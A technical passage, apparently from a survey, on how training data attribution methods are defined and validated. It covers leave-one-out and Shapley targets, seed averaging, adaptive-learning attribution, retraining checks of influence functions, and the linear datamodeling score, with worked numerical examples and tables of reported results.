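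Two methods that rank the examples differently may both be right if their specifications differ, but at least one is wrong if their specifications are the same. Li and colleagues found that changing a single choice in the specification can change the ranking even when the scores are exact. A disagreement between a method and a standard of comparison therefore shows an error only if both have the same specification. A method's accuracy under a specification doesn't show that the specification suits the user's claim.

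### One run or the average of many

"Retrain" is still ambiguous, because training is random. For a run with seed s, the leave-one-out effect is

$$f(\theta_{-m}^{(s)})-f(\theta^{(s)}).$$

This is the target for a claim about one particular model. Repeating the same run without an image takes more than keeping the seed. If the software shuffles 49,999 images instead of 50,000, the same seed generally gives a different order, so the result mixes the effect of the missing image with the effect of the new order. Setting the image's weight to zero wherever it appears leaves every other image in its place.

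For a claim about future models, the target is the average over seeds,

$$\mathbb E_s\left[f(\theta_{-m}^{(s)})\right]-\mathbb E_s\left[f(\theta^{(s)})\right],$$

which describes what the training recipe tends to produce. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* objects that such averages give the same score for every model that comes out of the recipe, so they can't explain one model in particular. An example that raises the loss in half the runs and lowers it equally in the other half has an average effect of zero, although it affected every model.

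Both averages must cover the same population of seeds. If a researcher retrains with many new seeds but subtracts the output of one finished model, even an example with no effect gets a score equal to the average output of the retrained models minus the output of that one model. This error is the same for every example, so the ranking is still correct, but the signs and sizes of the scores are unreliable.

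Averaging over runs also makes the choice of behaviour measure matter more. Li and colleagues prove that two measures give identical exact rankings if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Their proof compares one retrained model per example, and the result can fail for averages. Suppose every run without document A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4, while half the runs without document B give it 0.9 and half give it 0.01. The average probability is lower without A (0.40 against 0.455), so A seems to have helped more. But the average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability, is higher without B (2.36 against 0.92), so by that measure B seems to have helped more.

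### Changes in the spread of outputs

An average over training runs can also miss an effect entirely. Suppose every run trained with a document gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5, while half the runs trained without it give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is 0.5 in both cases, even though including the document made the runs agree.

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose comparing the whole distribution of outputs over training runs. Let X be the output of a random run with the example and Y the output of a random run without it. They consider three ways to compare the two:

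- the change in the mean, $\mathbb E(Y)-\mathbb E(X)$, which is the average effect above (they subtract in the opposite order);
- the change in variance, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)-\mathrm{Var}(X)$;
- the Wasserstein distance, which is the root-mean-square distance that outputs must move to turn one distribution into the other, when matched so as to make that distance as small as possible.

For the document above, these are 0, 0.16 and 0.4. The Wasserstein distance has no sign, so it doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

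In real training runs, different measures of influence can rank different training points highest. In a small regression task with one input variable, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point, $x_{30}$, moved the average prediction at a test input more than removing any other. Removing another point, $x_{31}$, moved the average only modestly but made the runs disagree much more, and it produced the largest Wasserstein distance. They also used influence functions to find handwritten digits whose removal would change the variance a lot and the mean only a little, and retraining without those digits confirmed this.

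To estimate such effects without retraining for each example, they train several models on the full data, shift each one by its estimated response to the removal, and compare the outputs before and after. The response can come from unrolled differentiation or, with less computation, from an influence function. They prove that the two converge as training continues, apart from a component along directions in which the loss is flat. The proof assumes, among other things, that the learning rate shrinks suitably and that training settles into a local minimum, which need not be unique. In a regression on concrete strength, the correlation between the two predictions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The convergence result defines what influence functions estimate in neural networks, where their usual derivation fails.

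Spread matters to a company that wants successive versions of a model to behave alike, but it is irrelevant to why a particular model gave a particular answer.

### Shapley values and the claim of uniqueness

The leave-one-out effect compares only the full training set with the set one example smaller. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, also counts what an example adds to smaller sets. Let $D_k$ be the average of $f(S)-f(S\cup\{z_m\})$ over all sets S of k other training examples, where f(S) is the behaviour measure after training on S. The Shapley value is

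$$\frac1n\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}D_k,$$

whereas the leave-one-out effect is $D_{n-1}$ alone. (Most papers subtract in the opposite order.) Equivalently, it is the average effect of an example when the examples join the training set in random order. If the loss on a fact is 1 with neither of two identical documents and 0 with either or both, each document has a leave-one-out effect of 0 and a Shapley value of ½, because each comes first in half of the orders.

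Its main attraction is a uniqueness theorem. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, list the four axioms behind it:

- Dummy: an example that changes the output by the same amount in every set gets that amount as its score.
- Symmetry: two examples with the same effect on every set get the same score.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of behaviour measures are the weighted sums of the separate scores.
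- Efficiency: the scores add up to the total effect of training on the whole set.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four properties. Papers such as *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) still give this as the reason for its wide use in data valuation. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* goes further and argues that uniqueness "eliminates the uncertainty and ambiguity" about which attribution framework to use.

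The theorem is correct, but it doesn't support that conclusion because it assumes f is already defined for every subset of the data. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, point out that ordinary practice defines f only for the full set. Suppose an analyst fits a standard regression with 100 variables to 1,000 records. With fewer than 100 records, the method has no unique solution, so the analyst must decide what "training" on them means. The analyst could defensibly switch to a more constrained regression or treat those sets as too small to train on. This choice affects the Shapley values, even though it doesn't change the model trained on all 1,000 records.

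The four numbers show how large the difference can be. Let f be the model's parameter, which is 0 before training. In the last column, a single number is too little data to train on, so the parameter stays at 0 until the set contains at least two numbers.

| Number | Leave-one-out effect | Shapley value | Shapley value, at least two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 | −0.44 |
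| 3 | 0.33 | −0.39 | −0.72 |
| 10 | −2 | −4.67 | −2.67 |

Both Shapley columns satisfy all four axioms, yet one shows the 1 raising the result and the other shows it lowering the result. Diehl and Wilson note that one software package ignores sets of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the task. They also show that a dishonest valuer could, with little effort, search the defensible definitions for one that favours particular contributors.

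Efficiency is the most disputed of the axioms. As Wang and Jia explain, many users only rank examples and don't need the scores to add up to a particular total. Without efficiency, the remaining axioms allow any weighted average of $D_0,\dots,D_{n-1}$. The leave-one-out effect is one such average, so these axioms give no reason to prefer the Shapley value to it. Another is the Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight and so depends mostly on sets of about half the data. For the 10, the Banzhaf value is −4. Efficiency does matter for dividing a fixed payment among authors, but in that case the use of the scores justifies the axiom.

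Researchers have changed the other premises too. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) drops symmetry and derives a different value. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) addresses owners of several examples, who can gain credit by dividing their data among smaller groups. Suppose any one of three documents is enough to teach a fact, and one company owns two of them. If each owner counts as one player, the company gets half the credit, but if it splits its documents between two shell companies, it gets two thirds. The paper adds a fifth axiom to rule this out, and the only method that satisfies all five adds up the values of the individual documents.

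*Data Shapley in One Training Run* defines f separately for each step of an actual run, as the change in loss if only some of the batch had contributed to that step. With a first-order approximation of the loss, the sum of the resulting Shapley values equals the ideal form of TracIn. The same axioms therefore justify both TracIn and the Shapley value from retraining, even though these scores can disagree.

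*The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, also objects that the approximations people use in practice don't satisfy the axioms. That is a serious problem for the estimates, but not for the Shapley value as a target. However, as *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (2026) notes, an example need not contribute its Shapley value to any particular set, and this does count against the target for many purposes. A developer who deletes the 10 from the full set will see a change of −2, not −4.67.

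### Sensitivity of a finished model

All the quantities so far require access to the training process. Someone who downloads an open model often has only its final parameters. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, argue that this person should ask a different question. Instead of how much an example contributed to the model, they ask how sensitive the finished model is to the example. Their standard is to train the finished model further, once on all the data and once without the example:

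$$\mathbb E_s\left[f(\theta^{+}_{-m,s})-f(\theta^{+}_{s})\right],$$

where $\theta^+$ denotes the parameters after further training and s sets the order of the data. The second term is necessary because most networks haven't fully converged, so further training changes their outputs even with nothing left out. An older alternative, the proximal Bregman response function, uses a special training objective that brings it closer to influence functions.

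For models such as linear regression, whose loss has a single minimum, further training to convergence gives the same result as retraining. Before convergence, the measured effect depends on when training stops. With the four numbers and a learning rate of 0.1, leaving out the 10 changes the parameter by −0.2 after one step, −1.30 after ten, and −2 at convergence. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training to use. The effect may be too small to measure if training is too short, but after too much training the result no longer describes the original model.

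They tested eight gradient-based methods against this standard on four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 photographs, and SST-2, a set of sentences labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples one at a time, averaged over 100 seeds, and computed the cosine similarity between each method's scores and the measured effects. Grad-Dot was among the best methods at first but got worse with further training. Most influence function methods held steady or improved, but never reached the highest similarity of the simpler methods. Averaging over more seeds raised the similarity, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 or 20.

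All the methods did much worse on the photographs and the sentences. In the paper's first version, the plotted average similarities reached only about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 on SST-2, where 1 is perfect agreement. Wei and colleagues argue that gradient methods are better understood as approximations to further training than to retraining. Their derivations support this, but their results suggest that even by this more favourable standard, the methods are often poor approximations for image and text models.

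On some datasets, subtracting the run on the full data left a bias, so Wei and colleagues instead subtracted the average of the runs with one example left out. A score of zero then means that an example's effect is typical of the examples tested, not that it has no effect.

Sensitivity is also a poor substitute for contribution. A model may learn a fact from one document early in training and keep it through many further steps without that document. The document's further-training score would then be close to zero, even though the model would never have known the fact without it. The two are easy to confuse. Wei and colleagues point out that *Influence functions in deep learning are fragile* (Basu et al., 2021) used further training as its ground truth to save computation.

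### When later data depend on earlier data

So far we have assumed that removing one example leaves the others unchanged. That assumption fails when a model helps generate its own training data. In reinforcement learning, for example, a language model may write answers, receive a grade for each, and learn from the grades. Removing an early example changes the model, which then writes different answers to learn from.

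Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, separates two target quantities for this case. In both, the early example still occurs but the model doesn't learn from it. *Replay* then trains the altered model on the later data that the original run collected. *Conditional intervention* lets the altered model collect its own. Let c be a possible sequence of later data, Q(c) its probability in the original process given everything up to the example, and $\theta(c)$ the model that results. A minus sign marks the same quantities when the model doesn't learn from the example. The two effects are

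$$\text{replay:}\quad f(\theta^{-}(c))-f(\theta(c)),$$

$$\text{intervention:}\quad \sum_c Q^{-}(c)\,f(\theta^{-}(c))-\sum_c Q(c)\,f(\theta(c)).$$

The effect of intervention equals the average effect of replay plus $\sum_c\left[Q^{-}(c)-Q(c)\right]f(\theta^{-}(c))$, which accounts for the change in what the model collects. Rege derives the corresponding formula for small changes in an example's weight.

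Suppose a model would score 0 on a final test without a particular early example. The example directly lowers the score by 1 point, but it also leads the model to collect practice problems that raise the score by 3, so the model scores 2. Without the example, the model would have collected problems that don't affect its score. Replay removes the example but keeps the practice problems it led to, which gives a score of 3. The effect of removal is therefore +1, and the example looks harmful. Intervention also lets the choice of practice problems change, which gives a score of 0. The effect of removal is then −2, and the example was valuable. Rege proves that the signs of the two effects can also differ in a bandit problem, where a learner repeatedly chooses between two options and sees the reward only for the one it picks.

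More replay doesn't determine the effect of intervention. Rege constructs cases that agree on the probability of every possible continuation and on the replay effect for each, yet differ in the effect of intervention. They differ because replay leaves out how the later data respond to a changed learner. A researcher can recover this information if the learner affects those data only through its own actions and the probabilities of those actions are known, which is nearly the case when training on fixed prompts with a fixed grader. The researcher reweights the logged continuations by how much more or less likely the altered learner would have been to produce them. This requires that the original learner could have produced any continuation the altered learner could. The gap between replay and intervention also shrinks with the square of the learning rate, provided that the rate is small enough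 and the action probabilities stay away from 0 and 1.

Rege also attributes effects to an occurrence, meaning one example at one moment in training, because the same text can have different effects at different times.

### Writing down a ground truth

An adequate ground truth has to settle all of these choices before anyone computes a score. Take the developer's claim that a forum post made a language model give the wrong opening year for a bridge. A complete definition would specify:

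1. The query and the behaviour measure: the exact question, and the probability that the model answers with that wrong year.
2. The unit: this one post, or the post and every copy of it.
3. The intervention: setting the post's weight to zero wherever it appears, with all other data in place.
4. The rest of the training set: everything else the model saw. A Shapley value would need a rule for averaging over smaller sets, and a definition of training on very small ones.
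5. The starting point and length of training: the original run from its initial weights to its last step, or a stated number of further steps from the finished model.
6. The later data: if the model generated some of its own training data, whether those data stay the same or the altered model generates new ones.
7. The seeds: the original seed, because the claim is about this model. A claim about future models would need a stated population of seeds, the same with and without the post.
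8. The comparison: the probability without the post minus the probability with it, and how large a fall would justify "made". For a claim about many runs, this could be a change in the mean, a change in variance or a distance between distributions.

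## Leave-one-out retraining as the criterion

Researchers who check attribution scores against leave-one-out retraining usually choose a few dozen training examples, retrain a small model without each one in turn, and correlate the measured effects with the scores. The correlation depends heavily on which examples they choose and how they retrain.

### The protocol

In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more careful checks, which had five steps. Their method, also called LoRIF, is an influence function that compresses each example's gradient so that the gradients for a large training set fit on disk. They compared it with LoGRA, an earlier influence function that stores its compressed gradients in full. LoRIF's more compact storage let it keep four times as many dimensions per layer.

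1. Fix the training set, the queries and the behaviour measure. They used 1,024 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, for training, and 487 other passages as queries. The behaviour measure was the loss on the query.
2. Choose the examples to remove before computing any scores. They drew 50 of the 1,024 passages at random, so they couldn't favour passages on which a method was likely to do well.
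3. For each seed, train one model on everything and one model without each chosen example. With 50 seeds, this took 50 × 51 = 2,550 runs of GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Runs with the same seed started from the same weights and used the same batches of eight passages in the same order. Removing a passage left one batch with seven and didn't shift the others.
4. Subtract within each seed, then average. For each query and removed passage, they subtracted the loss of the full model from the loss of the model without the passage, and averaged the 50 differences. They also computed the scores on all 50 full models and averaged those.
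5. Correlate. For each query, they ranked the 50 passages by score and by measured effect, computed the correlation between the two sets of ranks (Spearman's correlation), and averaged it over the 487 queries.

Matching the seeds ensures that any effect a seed has on both models cancels in the subtraction. Averaging over seeds makes the target the average leave-one-out effect.

The mean correlation was 0.397 for LoRIF (95 per cent interval 0.385 to 0.408) and 0.365 for LoGRA (0.353 to 0.377). If scores and effects were roughly normally distributed, LoRIF would correctly pick the more helpful of two random passages about 64 per cent of the time and LoGRA about 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Noise that remains after averaging over seeds lowers the correlation even for a perfect method, so both correlations probably understate how well the scores match the true average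 effects.

The intervals are narrower than the evidence warrants. They come from resampling the queries, but every query used the same 50 removed passages, so the intervals don't show how much the result would change with a different 50. Each run also lasted only 384 training steps, far fewer than pretraining a large model takes.

The way the software averages the loss in step 3 can change the sign of the measured effects. If it averages over only the passages left in a batch, each of the seven counts for a seventh of the step instead of an eighth, which is the same as replacing the missing passage with the average of the other seven. An effect of zero then means that the passage was about as useful as an average one. The shift should be similar for all 50 passages, so it hardly changes the ranking.

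A similar check is possible when a learner generates its own training data. *RL-IF* (2026) describes one on FrozenLake, a game in which an agent must cross a grid without falling through holes in the ice. Over 256 retraining runs, the agent collected new experience after each removal, so the target was what Rege calls conditional intervention. A method that accounts for the change in later experience had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.54 for TracIn, but TracIn's standard error was 0.17, so the difference could be due to chance.

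### Early checks, from digits to photographs

Koh and Liang introduced this kind of check to machine learning. They trained a linear classifier on 55,000 handwritten digits and picked a test image it misclassified. Then they removed the 500 training images with the largest absolute scores, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely.

The check also showed that the influence function greatly overestimated the effects of removing examples from the training set of a support vector machine. This classifier's loss is zero for examples it gets right by a wide enough margin, and rises in a straight line for the rest. The loss has a kink where the two parts meet and no curvature anywhere else, so the influence function can't reflect how close an example is to the kink. When Koh and Liang rounded off the kink to compute the scores, but kept the original loss for retraining,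 the correlation rose to 0.95.

Their only neural network in these tests had 2,616 parameters and hadn't fully converged. For the 100 images with the largest scores, again by absolute size, the correlation was 0.86. To save time, they removed each image in turn and continued training from the same trained model for 30,000 steps, rather than retraining from scratch.

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, asked whether the result holds for larger networks. They started with Iris, a dataset with measurements of 150 flowers, and networks so small that they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

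They then tested standard image networks trained with weight decay on handwritten digits and on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The table gives the rank correlations. For each network they used two queries, the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. For each query they removed the 40 training images with the highest influence.

| Network | Digits, highest loss | Digits, median loss | Photographs, highest loss | Photographs, median loss |
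|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network from Koh and Liang | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The correlations mostly fall as the networks get deeper, but each one comes from a single query and 40 training images. With samples that small, chance alone produces a correlation beyond ±0.3 about one time in twenty, so many differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Weight decay didn't consistently raise the correlations. For ResNet18 on the highest-loss photograph, the correlation was 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

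On ImageNet, the correlations for two queries were below 0.15. Basu and colleagues then doubted the criterion as well as the scores. They questioned whether removing one of ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs could measurably change the model, and suggested removing groups of them instead.

### A dispute about the procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the validation procedure may have caused the apparent fragility. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. They attributed the earlier result to a lack of repetition.

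That is a fair criticism of the Iris result, but their experiment didn't repeat the original exactly. They retrained only the last layer, computed scores from that layer's parameters alone, and removed the 40 flowers with the highest loss. Finding no significant effect also doesn't show that there is none. On larger datasets they found, as Basu and colleagues had, that correlations fell sharply as the number of parameters grew.

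Their second objection is to rank correlation. They show two cases with a correlation of about 0.85. For a small network trained on Iris, the estimates follow the true changes closely except in scale. For a network trained on digits, the estimates and true changes differ markedly. Rank correlation ignores size by design, so this is a problem only for some claims. Someone who wants a shortlist of documents to read needs only the order. The developer who blames a forum post for the wrong year also needs the size of the effect, which even a perfect rank correlation wouldn't show. Plotting the measured effects against the scores and reporting the slope would help.

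### Testing only the top of the list

Koh and Liang removed only the images with the largest absolute scores, and Basu and colleagues mostly removed high-scoring examples too. This saves computation, since a random training image probably has an effect too small to measure, but it makes the correlation hard to interpret.

Ranking by absolute size selects strongly helpful and strongly harmful examples and leaves out those in between. If half of the selected examples are helpful and half are harmful, a method that gets every sign right but orders the examples within each half at random would still have a rank correlation of about 0.75 with the true effects. On a classification task, signs may be easy to guess from the labels, so a high correlation among top-ranked examples may be weak evidence that the method can order examples that share a sign.

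Basu and colleagues tested the difference directly on the small digit network by comparing the 100 training images with the highest scores to 100 images around the 30th percentile. The correlations were much lower for the second group, and they conclude that influence estimates are precise only for the top examples. But the scores in the second group were also close together, and a narrow range of scores lowers a correlation even if the method is equally accurate throughout. Personnel psychologists have the same problem, because employers can measure job performance only for the applicants they hired, most of whom had high test scores. The correlation over the whole training set could lie between the two results or outside them.

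Testing only top-ranked examples also can't reveal what a method missed, because nobody retrains the model without an image that has a large effect but a low score.

Random selection, as in the LoRIF study, avoids these problems but picks few of the most influential passages. A random 50 of 1,024 passages includes, on average, only about 0.5 of the ten most influential for a query. The study therefore provides little evidence about the very top of the list, which is the part most people read. A researcher could cover both the top and the rest of the list by dividing the examples into bands by score and drawing some at random from each band, as long as the rule is fixed before anyone measures the effects.

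### Continuing from the finished model

To save computation, Koh and Liang, Basu and colleagues, and Epifano and colleagues all approximated retraining by removing an example and training the finished network a little further. Wei and colleagues later treated this further training as a target in its own right.

Basu and colleagues defend continued training as a shortcut because, where they also retrained from scratch, the two methods gave similar parameters and similar correlations with the influence scores. Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this for large datasets. When they plotted the loss on the query during continued training, it settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on the digits. The jumps suggest that the network had left the minimum where it started, but the influence function assumes that it stays nearby.

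Without a control run like the one Wei and colleagues use, the shortcut also mixes the effect of the missing example with the effect of the extra training. When Basu and colleagues trained their ImageNet model for two more passes through all the images, the loss fell by 0.679 on one query and rose by 0.066 on the other. If we compare a run that leaves out an image with the original finished model, we count such changes as the effect of the missing image. Runs with different data orders drift differently, so this error can also change the ranking.

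Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the procedure is flawed, low correlations don't show that influence functions are inaccurate. By the same reasoning, high correlations from this procedure, including the 0.86 for Koh and Liang's network, don't show that they are accurate. Studies that retrain from the initial weights, as Li, Le and colleagues did, are better evidence of whether influence functions are accurate.

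### The criterion problem

Psychologists who validate employment tests have long dealt with flawed criteria, because employers can measure job performance only through things like supervisors' ratings or sales. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, trace the debate back to 1917 and note that most of the field's pioneers took part in it. A paper in the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) calls the criterion problem "a web of problems".

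The textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* distinguishes the ultimate criterion, which is what the employer cares about, from the actual criterion, which is what someone measures. According to the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the actual criterion is deficient if it leaves out important parts of the performance, and contaminated if it also reflects something else. For example, a mechanic's grades from a training course may be deficient because they leave out how carefully the mechanic works on an ordinary day, and contaminated because they depend partly on skill at written tests. Messick describes the same two threats for tests, and here they apply to the standard that people use to judge the test.

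In attribution, the ultimate criterion is whatever the user means by influence, and the actual criterion is the measured leave-one-out effect.

Randomness in training is the most obvious source of noise in leave-one-out effects. *Under the Influence* (2026) describes these effects as highly sensitive to it, and Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, warn that a stable average may take an extremely large number of runs. The problem gets worse with more data because each example is a smaller share of the training set, falling from 1 in 150 on Iris to 1 in 60,000 on the full set of digits.

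Random contamination of the criterion lowers its correlation with the score, but contamination that the score shares can raise it. If a supervisor has seen the applicants' test scores, the supervisor may rate the high scorers more generously, which makes the test look more predictive than it is. In attribution, continuing training from the finished model instead of retraining from scratch may have a similar effect. This shortcut and an influence function both use only the finished model, so both miss what an example did early in training. They can therefore agree with each other while differing from full retraining. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) separates several gaps between influence functions and retraining, including this one.

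The amount of training can also distort the criterion, as a second experiment by Li, Le and colleagues shows. For each of ten queries, they ranked all 232,585 training passages in WikiText-103 and retrained the model without the top quarter. Perplexity on the query, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text, rose by 13.1 with LoRIF's ranking and 12.7 with LoGRA's. But they kept the number of passes through the data fixed, so removing a quarter of the passages also removed about a quarter of the training steps, and some of the rise may come from the shorter training. Shorter training doesn't explain the difference of 0.4 between the methods, because both rankings removed the same number of passages, but the 95 per cent interval for that difference runs from 0.02 to 0.86. When they removed only the top 128 passages, they couldn't distinguish the methods.

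The main deficiency of the leave-one-out effect is that it omits influence that examples share. Suppose a model learns the mean of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 10, which is 5.2. Removing one 10 lowers the mean to 4, an effect of −1.2. Removing both lowers it to 2, an effect of −3.2, which is more than twice as large because the remaining 10 still raises the mean after the first removal. With more copies of 10, the gap between the effect of removing them all and the sum of their individual effects widens.

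| Copies of the 10 | Effect of removing one | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| 2 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −3.2 |
| 5 | −0.43 | −2.14 | −5 |
| 10 | −0.15 | −1.54 | −6.15 |

As more copies of the 10 are added, their combined influence grows, but each copy looks less influential by itself. With ten copies, removing the 1 changes the mean by 0.60, almost four times as much as removing a single 10. Yet removing all the 10s would lower the mean from 8.15 to 2.

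Attribution scores can match leave-one-out effects well and still be poor estimates of the joint effect of removing several examples. With two 10s, the influence function gives −0.96 for each, which is a fifth smaller in magnitude than the leave-one-out effect of −1.2. The two scores sum to −1.92, which is 40 per cent smaller in magnitude than the joint effect.

Language models learn from text that is full of such repetition. If a hundred pages state the year a bridge opened, some copied word for word and others paraphrased, each page's leave-one-out effect may be so small that the measured ranking of the pages is mostly noise.

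A method that estimates these effects perfectly would also do badly at finding the pages that state the fact. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests this kind of retrieval by varying one property of a fine-tuning corpus at a time, and finds that attribution methods perform worse with redundancy. It also warns that agreement with retraining doesn't guarantee better retrieval, though for a different reason, the randomness of training.

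### What the effect still answers

The leave-one-out effect is still correct. Removing one 10 and keeping the other changes the mean by −1.2, so a score of −3.2, or half of that, would be wrong for that removal. Some decisions depend on this number. Suppose a company is asked to delete one web page from its training data, while copies from other sites stay in. If the average leave-one-out effect is close to zero, the deletion will barely change what the company's next model tends to output, and no other definition of influence would predict this better.

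The criterion falls short only when someone takes "the output would have been the same without this page" to mean "this page had no influence". A developer who wants to measure the shared influence of a page and its copies can leave them all out together. For the two 10s, that gives −3.2. Exact copies are easy to find, but paraphrases and pages that imply the same fact have no clear boundary. A training set of n examples also has $2^n$ subsets, so researchers who leave out groups usually pick them at random.

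A large, repeatable leave-one-out effect is good evidence that a training example mattered, but a small effect is weak evidence that it didn't.

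## Retraining on random subsets as the criterion

Removing one example from a large training set usually changes the model too little to measure, but removing a random half changes it much more. For a model that learns the mean of n numbers, leaving out one number typically moves the mean by about σ/n, where σ is their standard deviation. Leaving out a random half moves it by about σ/√n. With 50,000 numbers, the second change is more than 200 times as large, so it is easier to distinguish from the randomness of training.

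Random subsets also make better use of each retraining. Every retrained model carries some information about every example, since each example was either in its training set or not. Researchers can use the same models for all queries and all attribution methods, so a few hundred retrainings can replace 50,000.

### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues built a test on this idea and called it the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. It has five steps.

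1. Draw M random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size, usually half of the full set.
2. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds. Average the behaviour measure at query q over the seeds and call the result $F_q(S_j)$.
3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples left out: $G_q(S_j)=\sum_{i\notin S_j}\tau_q(z_i)$, where $\tau_q(z_i)$ is the score of example $z_i$ for query q.
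4. Rank the subsets by G and by F, and compute the correlation between the two sets of ranks.
5. Average the correlations over all Q queries:

$$\text{LDS}=\frac1Q\sum_{q}\rho\Big(\big(G_q(S_1),\dots,G_q(S_M)\big),\ \big(F_q(S_1),\dots,F_q(S_M)\big)\Big).$$

TRAK's scores have the opposite sign, so Park and colleagues sum the scores of the examples they keep, which gives the same ranking.

If the effects of examples add up and training noise averages out, the LDS equals the correlation between individual scores and individual effects over the whole training set. This holds for ordinary correlation with enough subsets, and only approximately for rank correlation. The LDS would then give the same result as a leave-one-out check that covered every example, and nobody would have to choose which 50 or 100 to remove.

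### A case with four subsets

This example again uses the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, a model that learns their mean, and the loss on the query 3 as the behaviour measure. The influence function gives the four numbers scores of 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and −1.5. Their exact leave-one-out effects are 1.5, 0.89, 0.39 and 0. The table shows a test of both sets of values on four of the six possible two-number subsets. Training here isn't random, so one run per subset is enough.

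| Kept | Left out | Actual loss | Sum of influence scores | Sum of exact single effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 | 1, 10 | 0.125 | −0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2 | 3, 10 | 1.125 | −1.25 | 0.39 |
| 1, 10 | 2, 3 | 3.125 | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 3, 10 | 1, 2 | 6.125 | 1.25 | 2.39 |

For $M$ subsets, the rank correlation is $1-6\sum d^2/(M(M^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. The influence scores swap the first two rows and leave the others in the right place, so $\sum d^2$ is 2 and the correlation is 0.8. The exact effects put the first row third, so $\sum d^2$ is 6 and the correlation is 0.4. With all six halves, the correlation is 0.77 for the influence scores and 0.6 for the exact effects.

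The influence function is badly wrong about the 10, whose removal leaves the loss unchanged, yet it gets a higher LDS than the true effects of single removals. This can happen because the effects don't add: removing the 1 alone raises the loss by 1.5 and removing the 10 alone does nothing, but removing both lowers the loss by 0.375. Using only four numbers exaggerates the problem, since removing half of so few is drastic. Still, the LDS and the leave-one-out effect are different targets. When the subsets contain half the data, the additive scores that best predict the outputs are close to Banzhaf values.

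### From datamodels to a standard benchmark

The LDS grew out of datamodels, which Ilyas and others introduced in 2022. A datamodel is fitted by regression to predict a retrained model's output from its training subset. Park and colleagues kept the prediction task but dropped the regression, so that they could test scores from any attribution method. They describe datamodels as an "oracle" for the LDS because the regression optimises nearly the same thing that the LDS measures. They had also considered judging methods by their top-scoring examples, which is subjective, or by success at a side task such as finding mislabelled data, which may depend too much on the task. In their experience, 100 to 500 retrained models give a stable average.

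The test is now standard. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) released collections of retrained models for running it and corrections for noise. Their collection for the CIFAR-10 photographs covers 300 subsets, each trained with 40 seeds, for a total of 12,000 training runs.

The table below lists some recent values, including results for two methods not yet described. ASTRA, from Wang and colleagues, starts with EK-FAC's approximate solution for the inverse Hessian and refines it over a few hundred iterations. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) present AirRep in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*. It is a small text encoder that they trained on the results of 10,000 earlier retrainings to predict which subsets help which queries.

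| Source | Method | Model and data | Kept in each subset | Retraining | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vary and colleagues | EK-FAC, average of 10 models | GPT-2 small, WikiText-2 | Half | 400 subsets, 5 runs each | 0.46 |
| Wang and colleagues | EK-FAC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Half | 100 subsets, several runs each | 0.25 |
| Wang and colleagues | ASTRA, average of several models | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | Half | 100 subsets, several runs each | 0.6 |
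| Sun and colleagues | TF-IDF (keyword matching) | Qwen2.5-0.5B, average of four instruction datasets | 1,000 examples | 100 subsets per dataset | 0.10 |
| Sun and colleagues | TracIn | Same | Same | Same | 0.11 |
| Sun and colleagues | LESS | Same | Same | Same | 0.16 |
| Sun and colleagues | LoGRA | Same | Same | Same | 0.18 |
| Sun and colleagues | AirRep | Same | Same | Same | 0.26 |
| Ilyas and Engstrom | MAGIC | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 99 per cent | Same seed in every run | 0.96 |
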